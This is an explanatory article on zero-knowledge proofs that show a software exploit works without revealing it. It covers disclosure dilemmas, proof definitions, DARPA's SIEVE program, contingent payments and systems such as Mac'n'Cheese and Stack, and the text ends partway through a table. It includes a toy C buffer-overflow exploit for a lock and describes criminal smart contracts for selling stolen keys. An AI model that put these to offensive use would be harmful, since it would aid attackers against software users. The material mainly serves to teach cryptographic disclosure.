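# Zero-knowledge proofs of possessing a working exploit or attack

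## What it means to prove an attack works without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof is a protocol that convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Cryptographers devised such proofs in the mid-1980s. Their best-known industrial use is in private cryptocurrencies such as Zcash, where a payer proves that a payment follows the currency's rules without revealing the payer, the recipient or the amount. A proof of exploit applies the idea to attacks on computer systems. Someone who has an exploit, an input crafted to make a program misbehave, can prove that it works while keeping it secret. Researchers have built such proofs for attacks on embedded chips and on large C programs. In March 2026 Google published one for a quantum-computer attack on a common form of encryption, as Bischoff describes in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*.

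### The discloser's dilemma

Someone who finds a serious flaw in software can report it privately or publish it. As *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) explains, publishing can harm the software's users, while a private report leaves the vendor free to ignore the flaw or delay fixing it. Vsevolod Kokorin, a researcher at the security firm SolidLab, privately reported a flaw that let an attacker impersonate any Outlook account. According to TechSpot, Microsoft replied that it could not reproduce the problem, and it did not attempt a fix until months later. Private reports can also stall because there are so many of them. Anthropic (2026), an AI company that uses its models to search open-source code for flaws, had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities by November 2, 2026, and knew of patches for 629.

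Publishing a working exploit gives attackers a tool they can use, sometimes within days. In spring 2026 a researcher using the name Chaotic Eclipse released details and working code for six unpatched Windows flaws, and attackers later used three of them. The researcher said Microsoft had ignored them first, as Paganini (2026) reports in *Microsoft Calls the Zero-Day Dumps Irresponsible. The Researcher Says Microsoft Started It*. A month later an anonymous researcher published exploits for at least 15 products without warning the vendors. Attackers were already using at least two of those flaws when SC Media published *Anonymous researcher dumps zero-day exploits for multiple software products* (2026).

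A researcher could announce that an exploit exists and withhold the details, but nobody has to believe them. Bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, face distrust on both sides. *Efficient Proofs of Software Exploitability for Real-world Processors* (Green, Hall-Andersen and colleagues) describes sponsors who must trust that researchers are not overselling a finding, and researchers who worry that a sponsor will change the reward after seeing the exploit.

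Many programs have settled for video. Microsoft accepts a recording as one form of proof of concept and has sometimes insisted on one. Jones (2025) reported in The Register that when the vulnerability analyst Will Dormann sent Microsoft a written description with screenshots, its security team would not proceed without a video. Dormann objected that a video would only show him typing commands already visible in the screenshots. Rogers recounts a similar refusal from a reviewer at Bugcrowd, a company that screens bounty reports. Video is also weak evidence because, as Green and colleagues point out, anyone can doctor a recording, and it cannot show that the machine on screen matches the one the bounty specified.

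### What a zero-knowledge proof guarantees

The prover holds a secret and makes a proof, which the verifier checks. For software flaws, DARPA (2021), the research agency of the US Defense Department, treats the vulnerability researcher as the prover and the software maker as the verifier. The statement is the public claim, including every program, bound and parameter in it. The witness is the secret that makes the statement true. In an example from NIST, the US standards institute, the statement is that a public number N is a valid RSA signing key, and the witness is the pair of secret primes whose product is N. In a proof of exploit, the witness is the exploit.

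A standard illustration uses a red ball, a green ball and a colour-blind verifier who suspects that the balls are identical. The verifier hides the balls, swaps them or leaves them alone, and shows them again. The prover then says whether they were swapped. The prover is right every time if the colours differ, but can only guess if they are the same. The chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. Repeating the test therefore convinces the verifier that the colours differ without revealing which ball is red.

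ZKProof (2022), a reference text from a community effort to standardise these protocols, formally defines the properties. Completeness means the verifier accepts whenever the statement is true and both parties follow the protocol. Soundness means a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. Many practical systems are sound only against provers with limited computing power. Theorists call these systems "arguments", though most people call both kinds "proofs".

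To show that a protocol is zero knowledge, its designers must supply a simulator, an efficient program that produces realistic-looking conversations without having the witness. ZKProof frames the test as a game in which a coin flip decides whether an adversary talks to the real prover or to the simulator, and the adversary then guesses which. The protocol is zero knowledge if no realistic adversary does noticeably better than chance, so that |Pr[adversary wins] − 1/2| stays very small. A verifier that could have generated the same conversation alone learns nothing about the witness from the real one. The simulator does not undermine soundness, because it has an advantage that a real prover lacks, such as knowing the verifier's random choices ahead of time.

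A proof of exploit must also be a proof of knowledge, which shows that the prover has a witness, whereas ordinary soundness guarantees only that a witness exists. Formally, a proof of knowledge requires that an extractor, an algorithm with special control over the prover, could recover the witness from any prover who succeeds. ZKProof illustrates the difference with the equation x = gʷ mod p, where p is a large prime and g is a suitable base. Every x from 1 to p − 1 has some exponent w, so proving that one exists is pointless, but finding it may be very hard. Similarly, few people would dispute that some input breaks a large, old program, so soundness in a proof of exploit has to mean that a prover without a valid witness has only a negligible probability of getting a proof accepted.

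### The general form, and a ten-line example

Let P be a public target program, x a secret input, and V a predicate, meaning an exact yes-or-no test that decides whether a run of P counts as a successful attack. The statement is:

> I know x such that V(P run on x) is true.

The proof must show that the run is genuine and that it passes the test. Cuéllar and colleagues use two flags in a simulated machine to record whether the run is valid and whether a vulnerability has occurred. Green and colleagues let V be any yes-or-no test on the execution trace, the step-by-step record of the run. The test might check that the processor jumped to an address the verifier chose, or that the program switched on a microphone it should not have been able to access.

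Consider a program for an electronic lock:

```c
int main(void) {
    struct { char name[8]; int admin; } s;
    s.admin = 0;
    gets(s.name);
    if (s.admin != 0)
        unlock_door();
    else
        puts("Access denied");
    return 0;
}
```

The function `gets` copies a typed line into memory without checking whether it fits. The array `name` has room for eight characters, and `admin` sits directly after it. The third line sets `admin` to zero and no later line changes it, so the door should never open. But typing nine letters causes a buffer overflow. The ninth letter lands in `admin`, so the test in the fifth line succeeds and the program unlocks the door. Eight letters are not enough, because only the zero byte that `gets` adds at the end spills over, and `admin` remains zero.

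Here P is the compiled program, x is an input line such as `AAAAAAAAA`, and V is true if the program calls `unlock_door` within 1,000 processor steps. The prover runs P on x privately and records the execution trace. The proof shows that the trace starts from the published program, that each step follows from the previous one under the processor's rules, and that one of the steps calls `unlock_door`.

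The verifier learns from an accepted proof that some input opens the door within 1,000 steps and that the prover has such an input, which is enough to justify replacing the lock. The verifier does not learn the input, the line of code at fault, or even that the flaw is an overflow. The proof also does not establish anything outside the statement, such as whether the lock on a particular door runs this compiled copy. Zero knowledge does not hide what the verifier can find by other means. Any C programmer would spot this flaw by reading the code, and the statement itself can contain hints, such as the name of the function in V.

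What a proof establishes depends on the choice of V. Green and colleagues distinguish a vulnerability, a weakness that might be useful to an attacker, from an exploit, an input that produces the unwanted behaviour. For the lock, "the program writes past the end of `name`" would be a predicate for the vulnerability, and "the door opens" would be one for the exploit. A proof of the exploit is worth more to a sponsor, since many bugs in source code never lead to a working attack on a real processor. If V were carelessly defined as "the program either opens the door or prints a message", every input would satisfy it, and a valid proof would establish nothing about the lock.

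### Proofs for one verifier and proofs for everyone

The game with the balls is an interactive proof, a conversation with one verifier. Cuéllar and colleagues also used an interactive protocol when they tested their system. A recording of the game should convince nobody else, because the two players could have agreed on the swaps beforehand. ZKProof calls this deniability, and it may be welcome in private negotiations with a vendor. But a public warning has to convince people who took no part in the conversation.

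A non-interactive proof is a single message, in practice a file, that people can copy and check years later. Some schemes require a private key to check the proof, so a public warning needs a scheme whose checking data are public. Green and colleagues suggest posting such a file when a developer declines to pay a bounty or when nobody maintains the software anymore. Users would learn that their systems are at risk without attackers getting the exploit.

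The Fiat-Shamir method is the usual way to remove the back-and-forth between prover and verifier. Wherever the verifier would have sent a random challenge, the prover computes a hash, a short, random-looking value derived from the statement and the messages so far, and uses it as the challenge. Changing a message changes the challenge unpredictably, so a cheating prover can only keep trying different messages until one gives a challenge it can answer.

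Cryptographers call this repeated trying "grinding". It is hopeless against long challenges, but it can matter when the target program uses little randomness. Green and colleagues give the example of address randomisation, a defence that moves parts of a program to unpredictable places in memory. The chip they studied uses 16-bit random values, which leaves only 65,536 possibilities. In a non-interactive proof, the prover can search for a value that suits the exploit, and the finished file will not reveal how long the search took. In an interactive proof, the verifier can supply the randomness after the prover has fixed the input. The interactive proof therefore shows that the attack works on average, while the non-interactive proof shows only that it works for some random value.

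### Ordinary programs as statements

Most proof systems can only handle a computation written as a proof circuit, a fixed network of additions and multiplications or of logic gates. Engineers used to build each circuit by hand. A zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM, is software that proves an ordinary compiled program ran correctly on private input and gave a stated public output. To prove an exploit with a zkVM, a developer can write a checking program that takes x as private input, runs P on it and outputs the value of V.

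*Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2026) breaks the process into four steps. The zkVM runs the program and records an execution trace. It encodes the processor's rules as equations that the trace must satisfy. The prover then generates a short proof that all the equations hold, and the verifier checks that proof without seeing the trace or rerunning the program.

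Soundness depends on those equations being complete. In the zkVM OpenVM, one missing check let a dishonest prover replace the 12-bit constant 0xFFF with 0x1FFF, a value too large for the instruction, and so prove a run that could never have happened. Wen and colleagues built a testing tool that found 14 previously unknown bugs across six leading zkVMs, all since patched.

### Why a hash commitment is not enough

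A hash commitment is a much simpler way to go on record. A researcher writes a document and publishes its hash. Nobody can feasibly recover an unpredictable document from its hash, and the researcher cannot later substitute a different document with the same hash. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* for vulnerabilities and exploits that Anthropic's model had found. More than 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched, so the researchers could not describe them, and they acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify. They promised to publish the documents once disclosure was complete, no later than 135 days after reporting each flaw.

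Anthropic's public ledger held 7,349 such commitments on November 2, 2026. Before Anthropic notifies a maintainer, an entry shows only the hash and a date. The severity ratings appear after Anthropic sends the report, and the project's name appears only when the disclosure window closes.

Once the document is public, a commitment is good evidence that its author had it by a certain date. Until then, it shows nothing about the contents. Carlini and colleagues concede in a footnote that the files "could be empty". A hash of the nine letters that open the toy lock looks no different from a hash of a shopping list, whereas a proof of exploit for the lock fails unless the secret input opens the door. A prover can also combine a proof with a commitment by showing that a secret input satisfies V and has a published hash h, so the prover can't hand over a different exploit after payment.

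### What a proof costs

A commitment takes a fraction of a second and works for any document, including a report in plain English. A proof of exploit takes far more work. The amount depends on the number of program steps to prove and the number of gates in the proof circuit, which is roughly the number of steps multiplied by the gates needed for each. *Reinventing Vulnerability Disclosure using Zero-knowledge Proofs*, from Trail of Bits, a security company that builds such systems, notes that proving time usually grows at least in proportion to the size of the circuit. The two parties also have to exchange data, or a single proof file if the proof is non-interactive, and the verifier has to spend time checking the proof.

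Designers can trade proof size against proving time. *Zero-knowledge Proofs of Binary Exploitability* compares two systems on the same task, 511 rounds of a standard hash function. A system designed for very short proofs took about 23 minutes, while the alternative took 23 seconds but produced a larger proof. Short proofs that are quick to check suit cryptocurrencies. A researcher with a long exploit and only one vendor to convince may prefer faster proving.

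The remaining work is done by people, and benchmarks seldom measure it. Someone has to choose P and V, model the environment in which P runs, and make sure that the predicate describes real harm. A bounty sponsor can do some of this by publishing the predicate with the bounty. For complex systems, Green and colleagues expect that the vulnerability researcher will have to do it, and must also persuade the sponsor that the chosen statement matters.

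## Before 2019: general proofs of computation and the first schemes for selling exploits

Theorists showed that proofs of exploit were possible decades before they were practical. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) introduced zero knowledge in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems (Extended Abstract)*. They observed that a proof usually reveals more than the fact that the statement is true. For instance, the obvious way to prove that a logical formula has a solution is to show the solution.

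Their definition has to hold even if the verifier cheats, and the 1989 journal version illustrates this with an example from number theory. A number y is a quadratic residue modulo x if some square number leaves the same remainder as y when divided by x. To test a prover's claim that y is not a residue, the verifier sends a series of numbers, each of which is either a random square or a random square multiplied by y, and the prover says which are which. An honest verifier learns nothing new from the answers, because it made the numbers itself. But a dishonest verifier can send 42 instead, and the prover's answer then reveals whether 42 is a residue, which may be very hard to work out for a large x. The paper therefore gives a more elaborate protocol that prevents this. About thirty years later, the first working scheme for selling secrets with these proofs also failed against a dishonest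 verifier.

### Every NP statement has a zero-knowledge proof

The 1985 results covered only a few problems in number theory. *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, first presented by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson in 1986, extended them to every statement in NP, assuming secure encryption exists. NP is the class of statements that have a witness a computer can check quickly, even if the witness is very hard to find.

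Their protocol handles only the problem of colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. It still covers any NP statement, because a mechanical procedure can translate the statement into such a network and its witness into a colouring. In each round, the prover shuffles the three colours at random, locks each point's colour in its own box and gives the verifier all the boxes. The verifier picks one line and receives the keys to the boxes at its two ends. If the prover is honest, the verifier sees two different colours. Because of the shuffling, they are a random pair and reveal nothing about the colouring as a whole. The digital version uses encryption instead of boxes.

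Four points, each joined to all the others, form a network of six lines. Three colours are not enough for this network, so a cheating prover must leave at least one line with the same colour at both ends. The verifier finds such a line with a probability of at least 1/6 in each round. The protocol runs for m² rounds on a network of m lines, which is 36 rounds here, so a cheating prover passes every round with a probability of at most (5/6)³⁶, or about one in 700.

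"This program has a bug that I can trigger" is an NP statement if it includes a limit on the running time. Checking the witness means running P on x for at most T steps and evaluating V. The prover needs only the witness and ordinary computing power. Cuéllar and colleagues therefore say that vulnerability proofs have been conceptually possible since this theorem.

The theorem was no practical help to anyone with an exploit. If a program translated into a network with a million lines, the protocol would require a trillion rounds, each with a new locked box for every point. A verifier willing to accept a one-in-a-million chance of being fooled would still need about 14 million rounds. Researchers also lacked a practical tool for turning a compiled program into a form a proof system could handle.

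### From a program run to a proof circuit

In 2013, Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and colleagues described a system in *SNARKs for C* that could prove that a program written in a subset of C had run correctly. Its proofs were zk-SNARKs, zero-knowledge proofs that are short, non-interactive and quick to check. The programs ran on TinyRAM, a simplified processor that the researchers designed for the purpose. TinyRAM reads its public input from one tape and its secret input, the witness, from another.

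Checking a program's run takes much less circuitry than performing it. Much of a modern processor's circuitry is for fetching data quickly and guessing which way a program will branch. A checker needs none of this, because the program has already run and the trace contains the results. For a 100-instruction program on a TinyRAM with sixteen 16-bit registers (storage slots inside the processor), checking that one step followed from the previous one took 708 gates.

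Memory is harder to check because the proof circuit is fixed in advance, while the memory cells that a program reads may depend on the secret input. A simple solution is to copy the whole memory into the circuit at every step. But a run of T steps can use about T cells, so the circuit grows in proportion to T², and a million-step run would need about a trillion copied cells. Ben-Sasson and colleagues instead supplied the trace twice, once in time order and once sorted by memory address.

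A smaller version of the electronic lock shows how this works. Suppose `name` has room for one character, at address 100, and `admin` is at address 101. The program copies two characters of secret input into memory without checking whether they fit. An honest input is a letter followed by a zero. The exploit is `AA`, and the computer stores each A as the number 65. In time order, the run looks like this:

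| Step | Instruction | Memory access | Register r1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set `admin` to 0 | write 0 to 101 | 0 |
| 2 | Copy the first character | write 65 to 100 | 0 |
| 3 | Copy the second character | write 65 to 101 | 0 |
| 4 | Load `admin` into r1 | read 65 from 101 | 65 |
| 5 | Jump to `unlock_door` if r1 is not 0 | none | 65 |

Real TinyRAM code would take a few more instructions, since it has to read each character from the tape before storing it. The prover also lists the four memory accesses by address, and by step within each address:

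| Address | Step | Operation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | write | 65 |
| 101 | 1 | write | 0 |
| 101 | 3 | write | 65 |
| 101 | 4 | read | 65 |

The circuit then makes three checks:

- **Step check.** Each row of the time-ordered table must follow from the one before under the processor's rules. Step 4 read 65, so r1 must now contain 65, and step 5 must therefore jump to `unlock_door`. This check takes the value read from memory on trust.
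- **Memory check.** The sorted table must be in the right order, and each read must return the value in the row above it. Step 4 returns the 65 that step 3 wrote. The check only ever compares neighbouring rows, so the circuit needs no copy of the memory.
- **Permutation check.** The two tables must contain exactly the same memory accesses.

Suppose a cheating prover has only an honest input, so that step 3 writes 0 to `admin`. The prover could falsely claim that step 4 read 65. The step check would pass and the door would appear to open, but the memory check would fail, because the row above the read contains a 0. If the prover changed that 0 to 65 in the sorted table, the memory check would pass but the permutation check would fail, because the time-ordered table has no write of 65 to `admin`.

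The researchers used a routing network to check the permutation. The entries go in in time order, pass through layers of switches and come out in address order. The prover supplies the switch settings as part of the witness, and the circuit checks that each entry moved only along permitted connections. The number of layers grows with the logarithm of T and each layer has T switches, so this part of the circuit grows in proportion to T log T.

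For the 100-instruction program, the full circuit had

> 4·T·log₂T + 1,116·T + 307 gates.

That is about 1.2 million gates for 1,024 steps and 1.25 billion for 2²⁰ (roughly a million) steps. Even in the longer run, the logarithmic term contributes only 80 of the 1,196 gates per step. More than half of the gates are used for the processor's rules, partly because, as Cuéllar and colleagues point out, TinyRAM simulates every instruction it supports at every step. Later systems reduced both the logarithmic term and the number of gates used for the processor's rules.

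On a machine with 48 processor cores, proving a circuit of about two million gates took just under 15 minutes. By the formula, a circuit of that size can cover about 1,700 steps, so the original toy lock, with its limit of 1,000 steps, would have fitted. The proof was 780 bytes, and the verifier could check it in less than 50 milliseconds when the public input was short.

Program length was a further limit, because at each step the circuit had to pick the current instruction out of the whole program. A program of 100,000 instructions needed about 100,000 gates per step. In *Succinct Non-Interactive Zero Knowledge for a von Neumann Architecture*, Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and colleagues (2014) reduced this to about 1,400 gates by keeping the program in the same memory as its data. They tested programs of up to 10,000 instructions running for up to 32,000 steps. Proving took about a tenth of a second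 per step, or a little under an hour for the longest runs. This capacity was still far too small for a browser or an operating system.

Both systems also depended on a trusted setup, in which someone generates one key for making proofs and another for checking them. The 2013 system needed a new setup for each program, while the 2014 system needed only one for all programs up to a chosen size. If a dishonest person runs the setup, the proofs may be neither sound nor zero knowledge.

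### Contingent payments

Even after a valid proof, either the researcher has to hand over the exploit first or the buyer has to pay first. Cryptographers call this the fair-exchange problem, which can't be solved without a trusted party. The proposals of the 2010s replaced a human intermediary with a cryptocurrency or a computer chip.

In 2011 Gregory Maxwell, a Bitcoin developer, proposed the zero-knowledge contingent payment, which turns the sale of a secret into the sale of a decryption key. Bitcoin Wiki's *Zero Knowledge Contingent Payment* lists selling exploits to software developers among its uses. For that purpose the buyer's predicate V would be true if the secret input put the program into a corrupted state. The sale then has four steps:

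1. The seller encrypts the exploit x with a random key K and sends the buyer the encrypted file and a hash of K.
2. The seller proves in zero knowledge that the file decrypts to an input satisfying V, and that the hash is the hash of the key that decrypts it.
3. The buyer makes a Bitcoin payment that the seller can collect only by publishing K.
4. The seller publishes K and collects the money, and the buyer decrypts the exploit. If the seller does nothing, the buyer can take the money back after a set time, such as a day.

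The payment also requires the seller's signature, because otherwise a bystander could copy K from the network and claim the money. Bystanders still see K, but they can't use it without the encrypted file. The buyer and seller don't have to trust each other, only Bitcoin and the proof system.

Maxwell waited almost five years for a suitable proof system. In February 2016 he bought the solution to a 16 × 16 Sudoku puzzle for 0.10 bitcoin from Sean Bowe, a member of the Zcash team, in a live demonstration at a conference in Barbados. According to Bitcoin Core's *zero knowledge contingent payments announcement* (2016), generating the proof took about 20 seconds on a laptop, and checking it took a few milliseconds. The circuit had to cover only the rules of Sudoku and five runs of a hash function, not the execution of a whole target program.

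The announcement also mentions a simpler scheme, Peter Todd's "paypub" (2014), which shows the buyer a random sample of the data in place of a proof. That may work for a large archive of documents, but it suits exploits badly because part of an exploit may not show that the whole works and may reveal the flaw.

The weak point of the 2016 demonstration was its trusted setup. Maxwell had let the buyer run it, reasoning that a buyer would have no motive to help the seller forge a proof. This protects the buyer, but a buyer who rigs the setup can destroy the zero-knowledge property, as Campanelli, Gennaro and colleagues showed in *Zero-Knowledge Contingent Payments Revisited* (2017). Their malicious buyer program worked with Bowe and Maxwell's unmodified seller program and extracted part of the Sudoku solution without paying. Princeton CITP's *Breaking, fixing, and extending zero-knowledge contingent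 payments* (2017) stresses that the attack affects only the version in which the seller trusts the buyer's setup, not Maxwell's original idea.

A few bytes of an exploit could be worth more than one cell of a Sudoku grid, because they could tell an expert where to look. Campanelli and colleagues proposed several repairs, but two years later Fuchsbauer (2019), in *WI is Not Enough*, showed that the efficient ones were also flawed.

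### Criminal smart contracts

*The Ring of Gyges* (Juels, Kosba and Shi, 2016) studied "criminal smart contracts", which let criminals trade safely with strangers. A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain and can hold money and pay it out according to its code. One of the paper's designs offers a reward for the private key of a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for the identity of websites. The thief encrypts the stolen key so that only the buyer can read it, and submits a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted file contains the right key. The contract checks the proof and pays the thief.

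Proving that a private key matches a public one is much easier than proving that an exploit works, because a short calculation can check the match. The parties must trust the blockchain and the setup of the proof system. No such calculation exists for physical crimes such as property damage, so for these the parties must also trust an authenticated data feed to report what happened.

Juels and colleagues found a flaw in the simplest version of the key-theft contract. The certificate authority could cancel its own key and then submit the worthless key to collect the reward. Their improved contract reduces the reward if someone supplies evidence that the key has been cancelled. A buyer of exploits faces a similar risk if the vendor is about to release a patch.

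### Sealed-glass proofs

*Sealed-Glass Proofs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) used secure hardware instead of proof circuits. SGX, a feature of some Intel processors, runs a program in a protected area called an enclave. The processor can then sign an attestation, a statement of which program ran and what it output. To prove an exploit, the researcher runs the target program and the predicate in an enclave on their own computer, with the exploit as private input. The buyer receives only the signed result. Because the processor executes the program directly, the proof doesn't need a thousand gates per step.

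Enclaves were already known to leak secrets to other software on the same machine. In a "sealed glass" enclave, the machine's owner can see the contents but cannot tamper with them. This leak is harmless for a proof of exploit, because the machine's owner is the prover, who already knows the exploit. Tramèr and colleagues combined the enclave with a smart contract to build a complete bug-bounty market.

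The buyer has to trust Intel and trust that the key that signs the attestations is secret. A prover who extracts that key can sign a false result for an exploit that does not exist. In 2018 Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues extracted attestation keys from SGX processors with an attack they called *Foreshadow*. Intel issued updates to block the attack.

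## DARPA's SIEVE program and the first demonstrations, 2019 to 2021

In July 2019 DARPA's SIEVE program invited researchers to build zero-knowledge proofs for far larger statements than cryptocurrencies need. The call for proposals, *Securing Information for Encrypted Verification and Evaluation (SIEVE)* (2019), notes that the US government has struggled to describe its cyber capabilities verifiably without releasing sensitive information. Its first example of a useful statement is that a piece of software is vulnerable to an exploit.

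### Why blockchain proofs did not suit large statements

The short proofs that suit cryptocurrencies are slow to generate, and in most such systems proving time grows faster than the size of the statement. DARPA wanted proofs for circuits with billions of gates. Even if proving time grew only in proportion to circuit size, the 2013 system of Ben-Sasson and colleagues would take about five days to produce a proof for a billion gates.

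Memory is another limit. Heath and Kolesnikov report in *Stacked Garbling for Disjunctive Zero-Knowledge Proofs* that Libra, a newer system with short proofs, used 24.7 GB on a circuit of about 60 million gates. At that rate, a billion gates would need about 400 GB.

SIEVE allowed large proofs and long exchanges between prover and verifier, but the work had to grow no faster than the circuit. DARPA considered a proof that ran for a day on powerful computers realistic for some uses. The target was less than 10 microseconds per gate in the first phase, 1 microsecond in the second and 0.1 in the third. At 0.1 microseconds per gate, a billion gates would take 100 seconds. DARPA ruled out secure hardware such as SGX, on which sealed-glass proofs depend. It also asked bidders to consider what the statement being proved reveals, since outsiders can learn where to look from a proof about one class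 of problem.

### Teams and contracts

DARPA planned for SIEVE to start in April 2020 and run for 48 months. On April 17, 2020, Galois, a software research company in Oregon, won a $12.6 million contract. It beat 12 other bidders, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Galois seeks to advance trusted computing and cryptography technologies using zero-knowledge proofs*. Galois' *Project Fromager* lists KU Leuven, Aarhus University, Columbia University and the Israeli company QEDIT as its partners.

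Later that month Stealth Software Technologies in Los Angeles received $8.5 million for a first phase (*DARPA asks Stealth Software to help advance trusted computing and cryptography*, Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2020). Both companies were due to finish by May 2024. Trail of Bits joined the program with Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, for a four-year project on exploits in compiled programs.

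### The April 2021 demonstrations

A year into the program, DARPA announced two working proofs in DARPA's *Researchers Demonstrate Potential for Zero-Knowledge Proofs in Vulnerability Disclosure* (2021).

Galois chose grit, a program that converts images for the Game Boy Advance console and had a known memory-safety flaw: certain inputs made it misuse the computer's memory. In an interactive proof, a researcher convinced another party in about eight minutes that the flaw existed. The same task had taken 17 minutes in October 2020, according to Galois' *Advancing the State of the Art in Zero Knowledge Proofs*, and took about a minute and a half by March 2024. The 2021 prototype worked only on programs that used a restricted set of language features. Galois later built a tool called Cheesecloth that handled larger C programs.

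Trail of Bits worked on compiled programs for the MSP430, a small chip common in embedded devices. Its main example was a proof that a secret input opened a smart lock. The statement resembled the one for the ten-line lock program, except that the proof circuit had to follow the rules of a commercial processor. DARPA reported sizes of 86 MB to 1.1 GB and checking times of 23 to 256 seconds on a desktop PC across a range of flaws. Some of the exploits got past defences such as address randomisation.

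In Green and colleagues' terms, Galois proved a vulnerability and Trail of Bits proved an exploit. Neither team used its proof to report a new flaw to a reluctant vendor. The flaw in grit was already public, and Trail of Bits took its locks from Microcorruption, a hacking game. The demonstrations were therefore good evidence that the cryptography worked, but they did little to show that a vendor would act on such a proof.

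Josh Baron, who managed SIEVE, expected the biggest obstacle to be explaining the proofs. In SC Media's *DARPA moves forward in quest for zero-knowledge proofs for vulnerability disclosure*, he says that laypeople usually doubt such a proof is possible. Another concern in the article is how closely a model matches the real system. A vendor may learn nothing about a chip from a proof about an inaccurate model of it.

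Size was a more immediate problem. Trail of Bits had estimated in 2020 that a circuit for the x86 processors used in PCs might need 100,000 gates per step. A 10,000-step exploit would then need a billion gates and a 48 GB proof.

### A shared circuit format

DARPA paid some teams to turn programs into proof circuits and others to build the systems that prove them. To connect the two, the teams wrote a common file format called SIEVE IR (intermediate representation). Galois' *SIEVE Circuit IR Version 2.1.0 Release* explains that the format describes a statement as a circuit of logic gates or of additions and multiplications. Each circuit-building tool needs only to write this format, and each proof system only to read it. Without a common format, five tools and five proof systems would need 25 converters.

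The teams finalised the first version of the SIEVE Intermediate Representation (IR) in summer 2021. *SIEVE IR v1.0 Retrospective* (Model, 2021) acknowledged its flaws but described it as the first widely implemented circuit format for zero-knowledge proofs, as far as its developers knew. By May 2022, Model's team at Stealth Software was proposing a redesign that put little emphasis on compatibility with the first version, according to *Replacing the SIEVE Intermediate Representation* (Model, 2022).

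### Mac'n'Cheese: streaming through a billion gates

Baum, Malozemoff and colleagues, in *Mac'n'Cheese*, describe an interactive system that researchers at Galois and Aarhus built with DARPA funding. The prover and verifier work through the circuit together. For each secret value x, the prover holds x and a tag τ, while the verifier holds a key made up of two numbers, α and β. The numbers satisfy

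> τ = α·x + β.

The verifier never sees x or the tag during the computation, so it cannot work out x. The prover cannot change x later because it does not know α. Suppose α is 7, β is 3, and a cheating prover's input has failed to open the electronic lock, so `admin` is still 0. The tag for 0 is 3. To claim that `admin` is 65, the prover would need the tag 7 × 65 + 3 = 458, which it cannot calculate without α. In the real system α is one of about a trillion possible values, so a guess would almost certainly fail.

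Addition gates need no messages. The prover adds the two tags and the verifier adds the two β values, which gives a valid tag and key for the sum. For each multiplication gate, the prover commits to the product, and the verifier later uses random challenges to check the products. If the parties check a million AND gates at a time, they exchange about one bit per gate. A version that checks each multiplication immediately exchanges more data but uses the same amount of memory however long the circuit is.

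Baum and colleagues proved a circuit of a billion AND gates in 139 seconds, using a laptop on the US east coast and a server on the west coast. The two machines exchanged 124 MB, compared with the 48 GB that Trail of Bits had estimated for a circuit of the same size. Running the circuit without a proof took 34 seconds. The proof took about 0.14 microseconds per gate, well within DARPA's second-phase target, though the hardware differed from DARPA's test machines.

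These figures exclude the work of generating the random values, with matching tags and keys, that the parties need before the proof starts. The test program used an insecure stand-in for the protocol that produces them. Baum and colleagues estimated that the real protocol would add at most 0.085 microseconds per value, and that the parties could do much of this work in advance.

Like the game with the coloured balls, the protocol convinces only the verifier who takes part. The verifier knows α and β and can use them to calculate a valid tag for any value, so it could write a perfect record of a proof that never happened. With the Fiat-Shamir method, the prover can send a single message after the preparation instead of exchanging several with the verifier, but checking that message still requires the verifier's secret key.

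Such a proof therefore cannot serve as a public warning. DARPA had said in *Generating Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Defense Capabilities* (2019) that it wanted statements it could share publicly. The Trail of Bits proofs served that aim better because they were files that anyone could check.

### Stack: hiding which piece of code has the bug

A vendor may have thousands of pieces of code, and naming the faulty one could be enough for an expert to find the flaw. A researcher might therefore prefer to prove only that at least one of 1,000 snippets has a bug. The obvious method needs a circuit for every snippet, so it takes about 1,000 times the resources of a proof about one. Heath and Kolesnikov, at Georgia Tech, found a way to send only about as much data as one snippet requires. Their system, Stack, predates Mac'n'Cheese and had funding from other US agencies.

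Stack uses garbled circuits. The verifier creates two random labels for each wire in the circuit, one for 0 and one for 1. The verifier also encrypts a small table for each AND gate, so that a prover with one label for each input can work out only the correct output label. The prover obtains labels for the secret input by oblivious transfer, a protocol in which the verifier offers two items and the prover takes one without revealing which. Only an input that triggers the bug leads to the label for 1 on the circuit's output wire, so the prover completes the proof by returning that label.

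The saving comes from XOR, an operation that compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ. XORing the same string twice cancels it out. If three garbled circuits were 0110, 1010 and 0011, their combined XOR would be 1111. A prover who could regenerate the first and third would XOR them with 1111 and get back the second, 1010. The proof has four steps:

1. The verifier garbles each snippet's circuit from its own short random seed, XORs all the garbled circuits together and sends only the result.
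2. For each snippet, the verifier offers either the seed or a secret string by oblivious transfer. The prover takes the string for the buggy snippet and the seeds for all the others.
3. The prover regenerates the other garbled circuits from their seeds and cancels them out, which leaves the garbled circuit of the buggy snippet.
4. The prover runs this circuit on the secret input, then combines its output label with the secret string and the labels for all the other snippets.

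A seed reveals the correct output label even if the snippet has no bug, so a prover with every seed could otherwise cheat, but that prover would lack the secret string. The final answer is the same whichever snippet the prover chose, so it does not reveal where the bug is. The prover first commits to the answer. The verifier then reveals all the seeds, and the prover opens the commitment only after checking that the verifier built the circuits honestly.

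Heath and Kolesnikov tested Stack on C snippets of 30 to 50 lines. One snippet reserved memory for a circuit board according to the board's name. It should have compared the whole name with "small board v11", but a common C mistake made it compare only the first eight characters. The input "small boERROR" passed this test, so the program reserved 10 memory slots. The input then failed a later test that compared the full name, so the program used slot 64, outside the reserved memory. The statement to be proved was that a memory access went out of bounds.

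| Method | Snippets | Data exchanged | Time on a local network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier garbled-circuit method | 4 | 5.25 MB | 0.22 s |
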